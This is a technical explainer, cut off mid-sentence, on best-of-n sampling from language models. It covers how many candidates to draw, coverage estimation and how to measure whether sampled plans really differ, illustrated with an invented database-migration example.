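# Sampling many candidate plans from a language model and choosing among them: best-of-n, diversity and mode collapse

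## Drawing several answers from a language model and keeping one

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get a better answer from a language model without training it further. A program sends the model the same request n times, grades the outputs with a scoring rule, and returns the one with the highest grade. Each complete output is a *candidate*, whether it is a one-line answer, a written plan or an agent's whole attempt at a task. The model that produces the candidates is the *reference model*. The *selector* picks among them, and may be a vote, a test suite, another model or a person. Researchers class the method under test-time scaling, which means using extra computation when a model answers rather than during training.

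### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes the prompt and the text so far and computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, the sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle starts again with the longer text. The formula has one adjustable setting, the temperature T:

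$$p(i) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token i. If two tokens' logits differ by one, the token with the higher logit is about 2.7 times as likely as the other at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5, and 1.6 times at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling. Temperature changes the tokens' probabilities at each step but not their ranking, which is one reason why raising it is a less effective way to get different plans than it seems.

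The probability of a whole candidate is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. If a plan's opening sentence names an approach, the rest of the text will normally follow that approach. A few early tokens can therefore determine the kind of plan, and the hundreds that follow may vary little more than the wording.

Most, though not quite all, of the variation between outputs comes from random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment that sampled 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from an open model at temperature 0, which should make every completion identical, and produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 completions gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".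 They differed because computers round their sums, the order of addition affects the rounding, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is processing together. When the company fixed the order, all 1,000 completions matched.

That first split was between two correct names for the same place, so counting distinct texts can badly overstate the number of distinct answers. But the 2025 paper *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in models that reason at length before answering, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change how often the model is right.

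### Where the probabilities and the scores come from

A model gets its probabilities from several stages of training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes for statisticians. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. All later training is called *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In preference tuning, developers adjust it towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts probability towards those with higher rewards. In most applications the reference model has been through all of these stages, which greatly affect how varied its candidates are.

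Preference tuning often relies on a *reward model*, a second model that gives an output a score. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train the reward model so that the gap between its two scores predicts the choice. In the usual version, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

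$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where r is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Only differences count: adding ten to every score would leave all the predictions as they were. A high score therefore carries no guarantee that an answer is good, only that it should beat lower-scoring answers to the same prompt.

The human choices behind such a score are noisy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained reward models on labellers' comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labellers had paid training, a shared chat room and regular feedback, but two of them looking at the same pair agreed only 72% of the time.

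A *verifier* is a selector that checks whether a candidate is correct. Some verifiers run the candidate, as when a test suite executes a program or a script compares a final number with the known answer. Others, usually language models, read the candidate and judge it. Checks by execution are much less noisy than preferences, but as Liu and colleagues point out, they exist only where someone can define correctness objectively, and even there they measure only a narrow kind of quality. A plan for a business usually can't be checked this way, because nobody can carry it out in full before choosing it.

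### The procedure, and two things it is not

Best-of-n takes three steps:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the reference model, using the same prompt and the same sampling settings.
2. Score each candidate with the selector.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Only the ranking of the scores affects the result. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, add that the procedure needs a rule for ties and a fallback for when no candidate is usable, details that write-ups tend to leave out. They also insist on treating the prompt, sampling settings, selector and stopping rule as one system, because changing any of them can change the measured performance of the same model.

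Their taxonomy separates best-of-n from two other ways of using computation to produce an answer. One is a single long chain of reasoning, in which the model keeps extending the same text, checking and revising as it goes, with no other draft to compare it with. If the model misreads the problem early on, it can recover only by detecting and correcting the mistake later in the chain. With n independent candidates, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others, though if the model tends to misread the problem in a particular way, many candidates will contain the same mistake. The two methods are easy to combine, since each candidate can itself be a long chain.

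The other is tree search, which scores partial work. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) used it on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The system split each solution into three intermediate equations. After each equation, it had the language model propose next steps and rate every partial solution as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", so that it could drop the hopeless ones. This can take far less computation than finishing every attempt. But if the rating wrongly eliminates every partial solution that leads to a correct answer, then, as Hariri and colleagues note, no later computation can recover that answer. Best-of-n avoids this by discarding nothing until every candidate is complete, although it must then spend computation on completing the bad ones too. That extra computation seems worth considering for plans, because the first two paragraphs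 of an unusual plan often look worse than those of a familiar one.

### From summaries to agents

Sampling several outputs and ranking them is older than the name best-of-n. In 2020, Nichols and colleagues used it in a collaborative storytelling system, with a ranker trained on the preferences of human workers. The standard reference is Stiennon and colleagues, who mainly studied reinforcement learning against a reward model. As a "simple alternative", they drew N summaries at temperature 0.7 from a model fine-tuned only by supervised learning, scored them with the reward model and kept the top one, with N between 8 and 512. This required no further training of the summariser and made it easy to compare scoring rules. When they selected by ROUGE, an older metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, human-judged quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they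 selected by reward model. The same paper gave an early warning about over-optimisation, in which pushing too hard on a score makes the real result worse.

A year later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, applied the idea to problems with right answers. They wrote GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and fine-tuned a model to solve them. They then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a separate verifier to predict the mark. For each new problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

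Cobbe and colleagues also found that the share of problems the model solved in a single careful guess mostly kept rising as fine-tuning went on. But the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few passes through the training data and then fell sharply. The model had grown overconfident, and its guesses varied less. They therefore stopped after two passes, so that the model's solutions would still differ.

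Voting needs no trained selector. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and returned the most common final answer. They reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while incorrect solutions reach many different answers. On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, from 56.5% to 74.4%. A much weaker model, UL2-20B, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting also draws many candidates and keeps one, but it is not best-of-n in the strict sense because it doesn't score each candidate.

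Voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other. Wang and colleagues say the method applies only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, unless there is a good measure of whether two open-ended texts agree. A program can check whether two maths solutions both end in "18", but two ten-page plans will never be identical, so counting votes among plans requires first deciding which ones are the same.

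Researchers then applied the approach to planning by language-model agents, which take actions as well as write text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, call it multi-plan selection: the model generates several plans, and a search or selection procedure chooses one to carry out. Their survey includes self-consistency and Tree of Thoughts in this category, though self-consistency fits only loosely because it is restricted to problems with fixed answers. Their main reservations about the approach are that generating so many plans takes a lot of computation and that language models may not rank them well. More recent work often chooses among candidates after the agent has acted. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), each candidate is an entire run, including its text, tool calls and finished product, and a verifier scores the record of each run so that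 the runs can be ranked.

### What has to go right

Best-of-n succeeds only if at least one candidate is good and the selector ranks it above the worse ones. If the candidates are a hundred versions of one mediocre plan, even a perfect selector will return a mediocre plan.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give both conditions a mathematical form. The first compares how much probability the reference model and a better target model put on high-quality outputs. If the reference model puts much less there, n has to be very large. The second measures the selector's error as how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two outputs drawn from the reference model is better. They prove that when this error is small and n is well chosen, best-of-n is optimal in win rate, which is how often the returned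 output beats a fresh draw from the reference model.

The proof is reassuring, but much depends on the "well chosen" condition. Their error measure averages over typical outputs, and the top scorer among several hundred is by construction not typical. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that the reward model's error on the winning output matters, rather than its average accuracy, and that selection tends to favor outputs the model scores too highly. Sriraman and Block accept that ordinary best-of-n remains vulnerable to this problem when n is large.

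In practice, the second condition, picking out the right answer, is often the limiting one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) lists two main obstacles to the approach: the difficulty of picking the correct solution from a large pool and the time needed to generate so many full solutions. On hard maths problems, its improved verifier raised accuracy with 64 candidates by up to 6% over the alternatives. Scores can also be too close together to separate candidates well. In one set of 180 candidate scores plotted in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, 139 lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so a selector has to rely on very small differences. However, the evidence that selection is the limiting step comes mostly from mathematics and code, where models sometimes find the right answer and researchers can confirm afterwards that it was in the pool. For open-ended plans, a missing option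 is harder to notice because nobody has a list of the options that should have appeared.

### A running example

This example and its numbers are invented. A company wants to move its main database to a new system with as little downtime as possible, and an engineer asks a language model for a plan. Over a very large number of draws, the plans fall into five *strategies*. A strategy is a class of candidates that take the same basic approach, even if their wording differs.

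| Strategy | What the plan does | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Live copy | Keeps a continuously updated copy on the new system, then switches all traffic over in one short pause | 80% |
| Double writing | Has the application write to both databases for some weeks while reads move across gradually | 12% |
| Backup and catch-up | Loads a backup onto the new system in advance, then stops the service briefly to add the changes made since | 5% |
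| Customer by customer | Moves one group of customers at a time, each with its own small switch | 2% |
| Move on first use | Puts a routing layer in front of both databases and transfers each record when someone first asks for it | 1% |

All five strategies could meet the request. The live copy is the model's *default*, the valid answer it gives most often, and it would be a sensible choice for many companies. Whether it is the best one here depends on facts the engineer may not have put in the prompt, such as whether the largest customers would accept a pause at the same time as everyone else. The shares measure how often the model produces each strategy, not how well each would work. Two live-copy plans may name different tools, order their checks differently and share almost no wording, but they still show the engineer only one way to move the database.

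## How many candidates to draw

The right number of candidates depends on how often the model produces the kind the user wants and on how the selector will find it. It is easiest to calculate with a perfect verifier, because then one correct candidate in the pool is enough.

### The chance of getting at least one

Suppose that a fraction p of the model's candidates for a problem are correct. One draw misses with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so n of them all miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance that at least one is correct, called *coverage* or pass@k, is

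$$\text{coverage} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

The same formula gives the chance that a particular strategy turns up at least once, with p as its share of draws. For the database example:

| Strategy | Share | Chance of appearing in 10 draws | In 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live copy | 80% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 2 |
| Double writing | 12% | 72% | almost 100% | 24 |
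| Backup and catch-up | 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |
| Customer by customer | 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| Move on first use | 1% | 10% | 63% | 299 |

Adding up a column of chances gives the average number of different strategies in a batch of that size. Ten draws contain about 2.4 strategies and a hundred contain about 4.5, though around 80 of the hundred plans will be live copies. The last column solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ for n. For rare strategies the answer is close to 3/p, so a 1% strategy takes about 299 draws. By the same rule, a strategy that has not appeared in 100 draws probably has a share below 3%.

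Nobody knows p in advance, so evaluators estimate coverage from a batch. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Draw n candidates, count the c correct ones, and for any k up to n compute

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k candidates, taken from the n, that contain no correct one. With ten candidates, two of them correct, there are 252 groups of five. Of these, 56 contain no correct candidate, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning right on average, because each group of five is a fair sample of five independent draws. Putting 2/10 into the first formula instead gives 67%. This shortcut is too low on average because the coverage curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p adds less coverage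 than underestimating it by the same amount takes away.

### Many problems of unequal difficulty

Benchmarks report coverage averaged over many problems. If the problems differ in difficulty, average coverage after two or more draws is lower than the coverage computed from the average success rate. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of draws and another in 10%, for an average success rate of 50%. A single problem with a 50% success rate would have 97% coverage after five draws, but the average coverage for these two is only 70%. By then the model has almost certainly solved the easy problem, but there is a 59% chance that it has failed the hard one every time, and solving the easy one again doesn't raise coverage.

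How far below depends on the hardest problems. After k draws the model has almost certainly solved any problem whose p is well above 1/k, and has probably not solved those whose p is well below it. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the share of problems with p below some small x is proportional to $x^\alpha$, then for large k

$$1-\text{average coverage} \approx C\,k^{-\alpha}$$

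for some constant C. This is a power law. When difficulties are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the failure rate is exactly 1/(k+1), so 99 draws leave 1% of problems unsolved and it takes 999 to get that down to 0.1%.

On a single problem, a fixed number of extra draws halves the chance of failure, however many draws came before. Under a power law with exponent α, each halving instead multiplies the total number of draws by $2^{1/\alpha}$. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) reports an α of 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. At that value, each halving multiplies the total by nearly eight.

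In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem and found that average coverage was still rising after thousands of draws. Bay and Yearick reanalysed the released logs in *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct on 27% of draws on average, but it solved 98% of the problems at least once in 10,000 attempts. The model is now old, but researchers still rely on the logs because so few public datasets have that many samples per problem. However, a check on the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, which are a bigger concern at 10,000 draws than at ten.

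The failure rate on any single problem should shrink exponentially as more candidates are drawn, but the average across problems followed a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the argument above to trace the power law to the tail of very hard problems.

### Predicting coverage from a small batch

Drawing ten thousand candidates per problem takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict the coverage curve from a few dozen. A common method estimates coverage at small k, plots it on logarithmic axes and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify several problems with this method. The points on the line all come from the same draws, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. Coverage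 may also not follow a power law at small k. In their tests, the line often predicted success rates above 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues' method for fitting the difficulty distribution did better, but consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

Their replacement has three steps:

1. Give each new draw to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems reveal little about coverage at large k, so this spends the budget on hard ones.
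2. Fit a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve on the interval from 0 to 1, to the success rates of the problems, using the counts of successes and attempts directly.
3. Average $1-(1-p)^k$ over the fitted distribution.

Tests of the newer forecasting method used maths problems, programming problems and AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests on which "success" means getting past a model's safeguards. With 10,000 draws in total, or 50 to 100 per problem, its forecasts were closer to the measured coverage than those of the older methods.

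That improvement still depends on the beta distribution being roughly the right shape. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that data from n runs per problem generally can't show whether it is. The chance of failing k times, $(1-p)^k$, is a polynomial in p of degree k. Counts of successes in n runs determine the average of every polynomial up to degree n but, except in special cases, not of any polynomial of higher degree. Coverage at k ≤ n is therefore measurable, but for larger k two different mixtures of difficulty can produce identical counts and very different coverage. Adding problems makes the counts more precise, but only more runs per problem can remove the ambiguity.

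Singh and Singh used the 10,000-draw logs to work out how closely the failure rate after 1,000 draws could be estimated from only 16 runs per problem, even with an unlimited supply of similar problems. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, the rate could have been between 0.003% and 7.6%. In the logs, it was about 3.1%. With 64 runs per problem, the range shrank to between 3.1% and 3.2%, so a moderate number of runs can sometimes be enough.

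On MATH, the beta fit overstated failure by a third or more, which is tolerable for many purposes. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, while the rate calculated from the logs was about 0.2%. Almost all of the real failure came from one problem that the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, and a smooth curve fitted to 126 much easier problems did not capture it. This kind of forecast is reasonable for budgeting, but it is weak evidence that a rare event, such as a dangerous plan, won't happen in a million draws.

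### Why independent draws look alike

Once the prompt and settings are fixed, the draws are independent, even if 80 plans out of 100 describe a live copy. Each draw comes from the same distribution, and no draw affects another. If the first plan is a live copy, the chance that the second is one too is still 80%. The plans look alike because the distribution puts most of its probability on one strategy. Two random draws share a strategy about 66% of the time.

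Bay and Yearick tested whether a model's success rate on a problem shifts between sessions by more than chance. They used logs in which a small Llama model had answered each of 500 MATH problems 256 times in each of five separate sessions. The correlation was 0.0007, which is practically zero. The 256 answers to a typical problem were still concentrated, with about as much spread as 13 equally common answers. Asking again in a new session therefore doesn't make the answers more varied, because it samples from the same distribution. Getting different plans requires changing that distribution, for example through the prompt.

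Their paper can also cause the confusion, because its introduction likens repeated attempts to members of one household in a survey. The correlation behind that comparison arises only when someone pools attempts from many problems. In the two-problem example above, a correct draw from an unidentified problem is a hint that the problem is the easy one, and it raises the chance that the next draw will be correct from 50% to 82%. Bay and Yearick build their "effective number of samples" on this correlation, ρ:

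$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

They found ρ between 0.4 and 0.6 in the Brown logs. For estimating a model's average accuracy, 10,000 draws per problem are therefore about as informative as two independent draws. After a couple of draws on each problem, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which problems are in the benchmark, so adding problems helps more than adding draws. The figure doesn't measure how many different strategies the draws contain, and it doesn't help an engineer decide how many plans to draw for a single database migration.

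### How quickly new strategies run out

Direct evidence about strategies is much scarcer than evidence about correct answers, because someone has to decide which solutions use the same strategy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 80 problems from American school mathematics competitions. They sorted human solutions from the Art of Problem Solving website into 217 strategies, grouping solutions that depended on the same decisive step. One problem is to count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. One strategy is to count the arrangements of all nine cubes, because removing the last cube from each arrangement gives every tower exactly once. Another is to count the towers separately for each colour of the cube left out, then add the totals. Both give 1,260, so checking the answer doesn't show which strategy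 was used.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model got at least 95% of the problems right when asked for one solution. The models produced between 110 and 184 valid strategies each when asked for several distinct ones, some of which were not in the human set. Two AI coders labelled the strategies, and people settled their disagreements.

For 20 of the problems, Yang and colleagues ran the request for several strategies three times. The total number of distinct strategies rose from 144 after the first run to 167 after the second and 177 after the third. The second repeat added fewer than the first, as one would expect if the common strategies appear early and only rare ones remain. These totals add up the four models' separate counts, so a strategy that two models found counts twice. Gemini, the most varied, went from 46 to 52 to 54, and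 Claude from 28 to 30 to 33.

Three runs are too few to show where the totals would level off. The runs also differ from ordinary best-of-n because each one asked for a list, so the model could see its earlier solutions as it wrote the next. Independent requests for a single solution might well produce more repeats. The human solutions provide a list of 55 strategies that should have appeared across the 20 problems, which most tests of this kind lack. After three runs, Gemini had found 39 of them and Claude 30.

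### Deciding when to stop

The number of candidates to draw depends on what they are for. If a test suite can recognise a correct candidate, the program can draw one at a time and stop at the first that passes, which takes 1/p draws on average if each draw passes with probability p. If the selector is a vote, the program can stop once one answer is clearly ahead, because [further draws mostly confirm the model's most common answer, right or wrong]. If the user wants to see the range of options, the table above gives a starting point of about three times the reciprocal of the smallest share worth catching. For example, a company that wants to catch a strategy that appears in 5% of plans needs about 60 plans.

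That calculation assumes a share in advance. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the batch itself. Suppose the engineer has 50 plans and sorts them into strategies, giving classes of 41, 6, 1, 1 and 1. Set each plan aside in turn and ask whether its strategy appears among the other 49. For three plans it doesn't, so three plans in 50 were new relative to the rest. The estimate is that about 3/50, or 6%, of further draws will belong to strategies not yet seen:

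$$\text{chance that the next draw is new} \approx \frac{\text{number of strategies seen exactly once}}{\text{number of draws}}$$

The engineer can compare that 6% with the price of a draw. At this rate, another 50 plans would contain about three from strategies outside the current five, and those three might share a strategy. If the next batch leaves no strategy with only one plan, the estimate drops to zero, and more draws from the same prompt are probably a waste.

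The estimate is right on average over many batches but can be well off for any one of them, particularly when it is based on a count as small as three. If the five classes were those in the running example, the true chance of something new would be zero, because the model has no sixth strategy. The estimate also depends on how well the plans are sorted. Someone who splits live-copy plans by the tool they use will create extra singletons and keep drawing for no reason.

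A more serious limitation is that Good–Turing describes only what this model will produce from this prompt. An estimate of zero means more samples will probably add no new plans, but the best plan may still be missing. Sampling alone has the same limit even with perfect checking. In the Brown logs, Llama-3-70B-Instruct made 10,000 attempts at each of 140 programming-contest problems and never solved 87 of them.

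### Adaptive best-of-n

When the selector gives scores, the program can use the scores so far to decide whether to continue. Raw reward-model scores have no fixed scale, so it helps to convert each one to a rank u, the chance that a fresh draw would score lower. The best of n candidates has an average rank of n/(n+1). That is 91% for ten candidates, 98% for 40 and 99% for 100, so most of the gain comes early. If the best candidate so far has rank u, then N more draws will raise the best rank by an average of

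$$\text{EI}(u,N)=\frac{N}{N+1}-u+\frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}$$

If the best candidate so far is at the 90th percentile of the model's outputs (u = 90%), ten more draws have an expected improvement of 3.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.05 at the 99th percentile. The basic adaptive rule is to draw one candidate at a time and stop when the expected improvement from the next is worth less than the cost of generating it. If the first draw on an easy prompt happens to be very good, sampling stops almost immediately.

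Drawing one at a time is slow, however, since each request waits for the last to finish. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, limit the process to two batches and treat waiting time as a cost:

1. Draw a first batch, with its size set in advance from the prices of computation and delay. Score the candidates and record how long the batch took.
2. Estimate the rank of the best score, using the rest of the batch and a statistical model trained on other prompts.
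3. For every possible size of second batch, calculate the expected improvement and subtract the cost of the draws and of the predicted wait. A slow first batch usually means a busy server, so it predicts a slow second one.
4. If some size gives a net gain, draw the best one. Otherwise stop. Return the highest-scoring candidate from everything drawn.

The savings were modest. Jacobson and colleagues ran simulations with stored scores from four language models and three reward models, and compared the draws and delay needed to match the score of best-of-40. When delay was not counted, their method used 10% fewer draws. It would have used 25% fewer if it had known the true ranks, and drawing one at a time could have cut the number almost in half. When delay was counted, the method reduced the combined total of draws and delay by 0 to 28%, with the largest reduction when delay was weighted heavily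 and grew in proportion to batch size. They have not yet tried the method on a live server.

All of these figures measure rank according to the reward model. An adaptive rule reaches a high score with fewer candidates, but if the score is flawed, it will also reach the wrong candidate with fewer. Past some n, a higher score can go with lower quality, and a stopping rule based only on scores cannot detect this. Such a rule also ignores variety, so if the first live-copy plan scores at the 99th percentile, the program stops there.

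### Spreading a budget over many problems

A team with hundreds of problems and one budget has a different choice to make, which is where the next draw should go. Meir and colleagues propose a method for this called Reset-and-Discard. It needs a verifier and works as follows:

1. Put all the problems in a queue.
2. Make one attempt at the problem in front.
3. If the verifier accepts the answer, remove the problem for good. If not, send it to the back of the queue.
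4. Continue until the budget runs out or the queue is empty.

It works because a failed attempt is evidence that a problem is hard. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a fresh problem has a 50% chance of being solved on the next attempt, but one that has already failed eight times has only a 10% chance. Trying the problems with the fewest failures first tends to solve the easy ones before using more attempts on the hard ones. Meir and colleagues prove that, among methods based on independent attempts at problems of unknown difficulty, returning to the queue after every attempt is the best choice. The advantage remains with an imperfect verifier, as long as the rates at which it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones add up to less than one.

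On GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in one pass through the queue. With the same number of attempts, it solved 34% when it stayed on each problem until solving it. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full run of a coding agent on a real software issue, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts to solve the same share of issues.

Those ratios depend heavily on the comparison policy, which never gives up on a problem and so can spend the whole budget on one that is nearly impossible. Few engineers would run a system that way, and a simple cap on attempts per problem would close much of the gap. Reset-and-Discard's ordering is still worth adopting, because it adds no overhead and requires no guess about where to set the cap. It puts off the hardest problems because it is meant to solve as many as possible, whereas Kazdan and colleagues send draws to those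 problems because they want to predict the coverage curve.

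## Measuring whether the candidates really differ

An engineer with a hundred migration plans needs to know how many different options they contain. Two live-copy plans that share almost no sentences should count as one option, while a live-copy plan and a double-writing plan written from the same template should count as two. Most common measures get at least one of these cases wrong.

### Word overlap

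The simplest measures compare n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in a pool of texts divided by the total:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{different n-grams}}{\text{all n-grams}}$$

The ratio falls as the pool grows because common phrases recur, so fifty answers will score lower than three from an equally varied source. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided pooled ratios because they had 50 answers per prompt from each model but only about three from people.

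Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) correct for length. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, give the formula as

$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

where U is the number of different n-grams, T the total number and V the size of the model's vocabulary. The denominator is how many different items T random draws from V equally likely ones would give on average. With V = 100,000, that is 995 for a text of 1,000 n-grams but only about 63,000 for a text of 100,000, so the longer text can repeat itself much more before its score drops.

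Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Each candidate takes a turn as the text, with all the others as references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{BLEU}\big(y_i,\{y_j: j\neq i\}\big)$$

A high score means a lot of repetition. The score also depends on the size of the pool, because each added candidate gives the others one more reference to match.

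None of these measures detect paraphrases, so two live-copy plans look distinct when they use different words. Shared headings and stock phrases can also make plans with different strategies look alike.

### Embedding distance and the Vendi Score

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For n candidates with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the average distance is

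$$D = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Karouzos and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on Olmo 3, an open family of models, with 16 outputs per prompt. On story-writing prompts, EAD rose from 0.23 for the model before post-training to 0.80 for the finished reasoning version, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied, so someone using EAD alone would have concluded that variety had more than tripled.

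Embeddings can also mislead, because garbled text scores as very diverse. In tests by Davey and colleagues, the smallest Gemma 3 models seemed unusually varied in Japanese and Basque until the researchers read the logs and found incoherent strings of characters. Embeddings are also still affected by vocabulary. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that repeating the same terms brings texts closer together, and all migration plans use many of the same terms.

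An average distance also doesn't show how the pool divides into groups. Suppose two plans have a similarity of 0.9 if they share a strategy and 0.7 if they don't. The pool in the running example, which has five strategies, then has an average similarity of 0.83. A pool of only live-copy plans could have the same average if their wording varied slightly more.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn the similarities into a count. Put the similarity of every pair of candidates in an n-by-n matrix, with ones on the diagonal, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result are never negative and add up to one, so they behave like shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

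$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

It is 1 if all the candidates are identical and n if no two have anything in common. If similarity is 1 within a strategy and 0 between strategies, the eigenvalues are the strategies' shares of the pool.

The user has to choose the Vendi Score's similarity function, and with cosine similarity a pool with one strategy can score higher than a pool with several. Suppose 100 plans are divided equally among five strategies, with identical texts within each strategy and a similarity of 0.7 between strategies. Their Vendi Score is 2.4 rather than 5. Another 100 plans all use the live-copy strategy, and every pair has a similarity of 0.86, which is about the average that Davey and colleagues measured between one model's answers to the same prompt. These plans score 2.8 because their many small differences in wording add up.

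### Contradiction between outputs

Another approach compares what the candidates claim. A natural language inference (NLI) model estimates the probability that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, average the result over both directions to get $s_{ij}$ for each pair, and compute

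$$D_{\text{NLI}} = 1-\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}$$

A value near 0 means the outputs entail one another, and a value above 1 means they contradict one another more than they agree. The measure can detect differences that embeddings tend to miss, such as when one plan requires the service to stop and an otherwise similar plan requires it to keep running.

But a contradiction can be trivial or a mistake. Two live-copy plans contradict each other if they schedule the switch for different nights, while a live-copy plan and a double-writing plan may not. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the score rose from 0.70 to 0.87 when the researchers stopped the Olmo reasoning model from reasoning before it answered. The researchers attribute the rise to a greater variety of wrong answers, not to new strategies. NLI models are trained on single sentences, so the method pairs up sentences by their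 position in each text, which would work badly for two ten-page plans.

### Counting classes

You can also group candidates that are the same in the way that matters and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two outputs as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this standard, two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same.

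The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of outputs by hand, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100, where it agreed with the human labels 79% of the time. To sort a batch, their program compares each new output with a random member of each existing class. It puts the output in the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. Their measure, distinct$_k$, is the number of classes among k outputs.

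Classifier errors can inflate that number. If the classifier wrongly separated 21% of equivalent pairs at random, ten versions of one answer would count as about two classes. The error rate on close duplicates must be lower, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, averaged only 1.76 classes in ten outputs. Still, classifier errors may account for the difference between a score of 1.8 and one of 2.2.

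For outputs with a formal structure, a program can assign the classes by fixed rules. Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, did this for database queries written in SQL. They parsed each query into a tree and derived its strategy from the tree's structure, so that a query that joins two tables counts as different from one that filters through a nested subquery. Their measure, U@k, is the expected number of different correct strategies in k draws. If $c_s$ of n draws are correct and use strategy s, then

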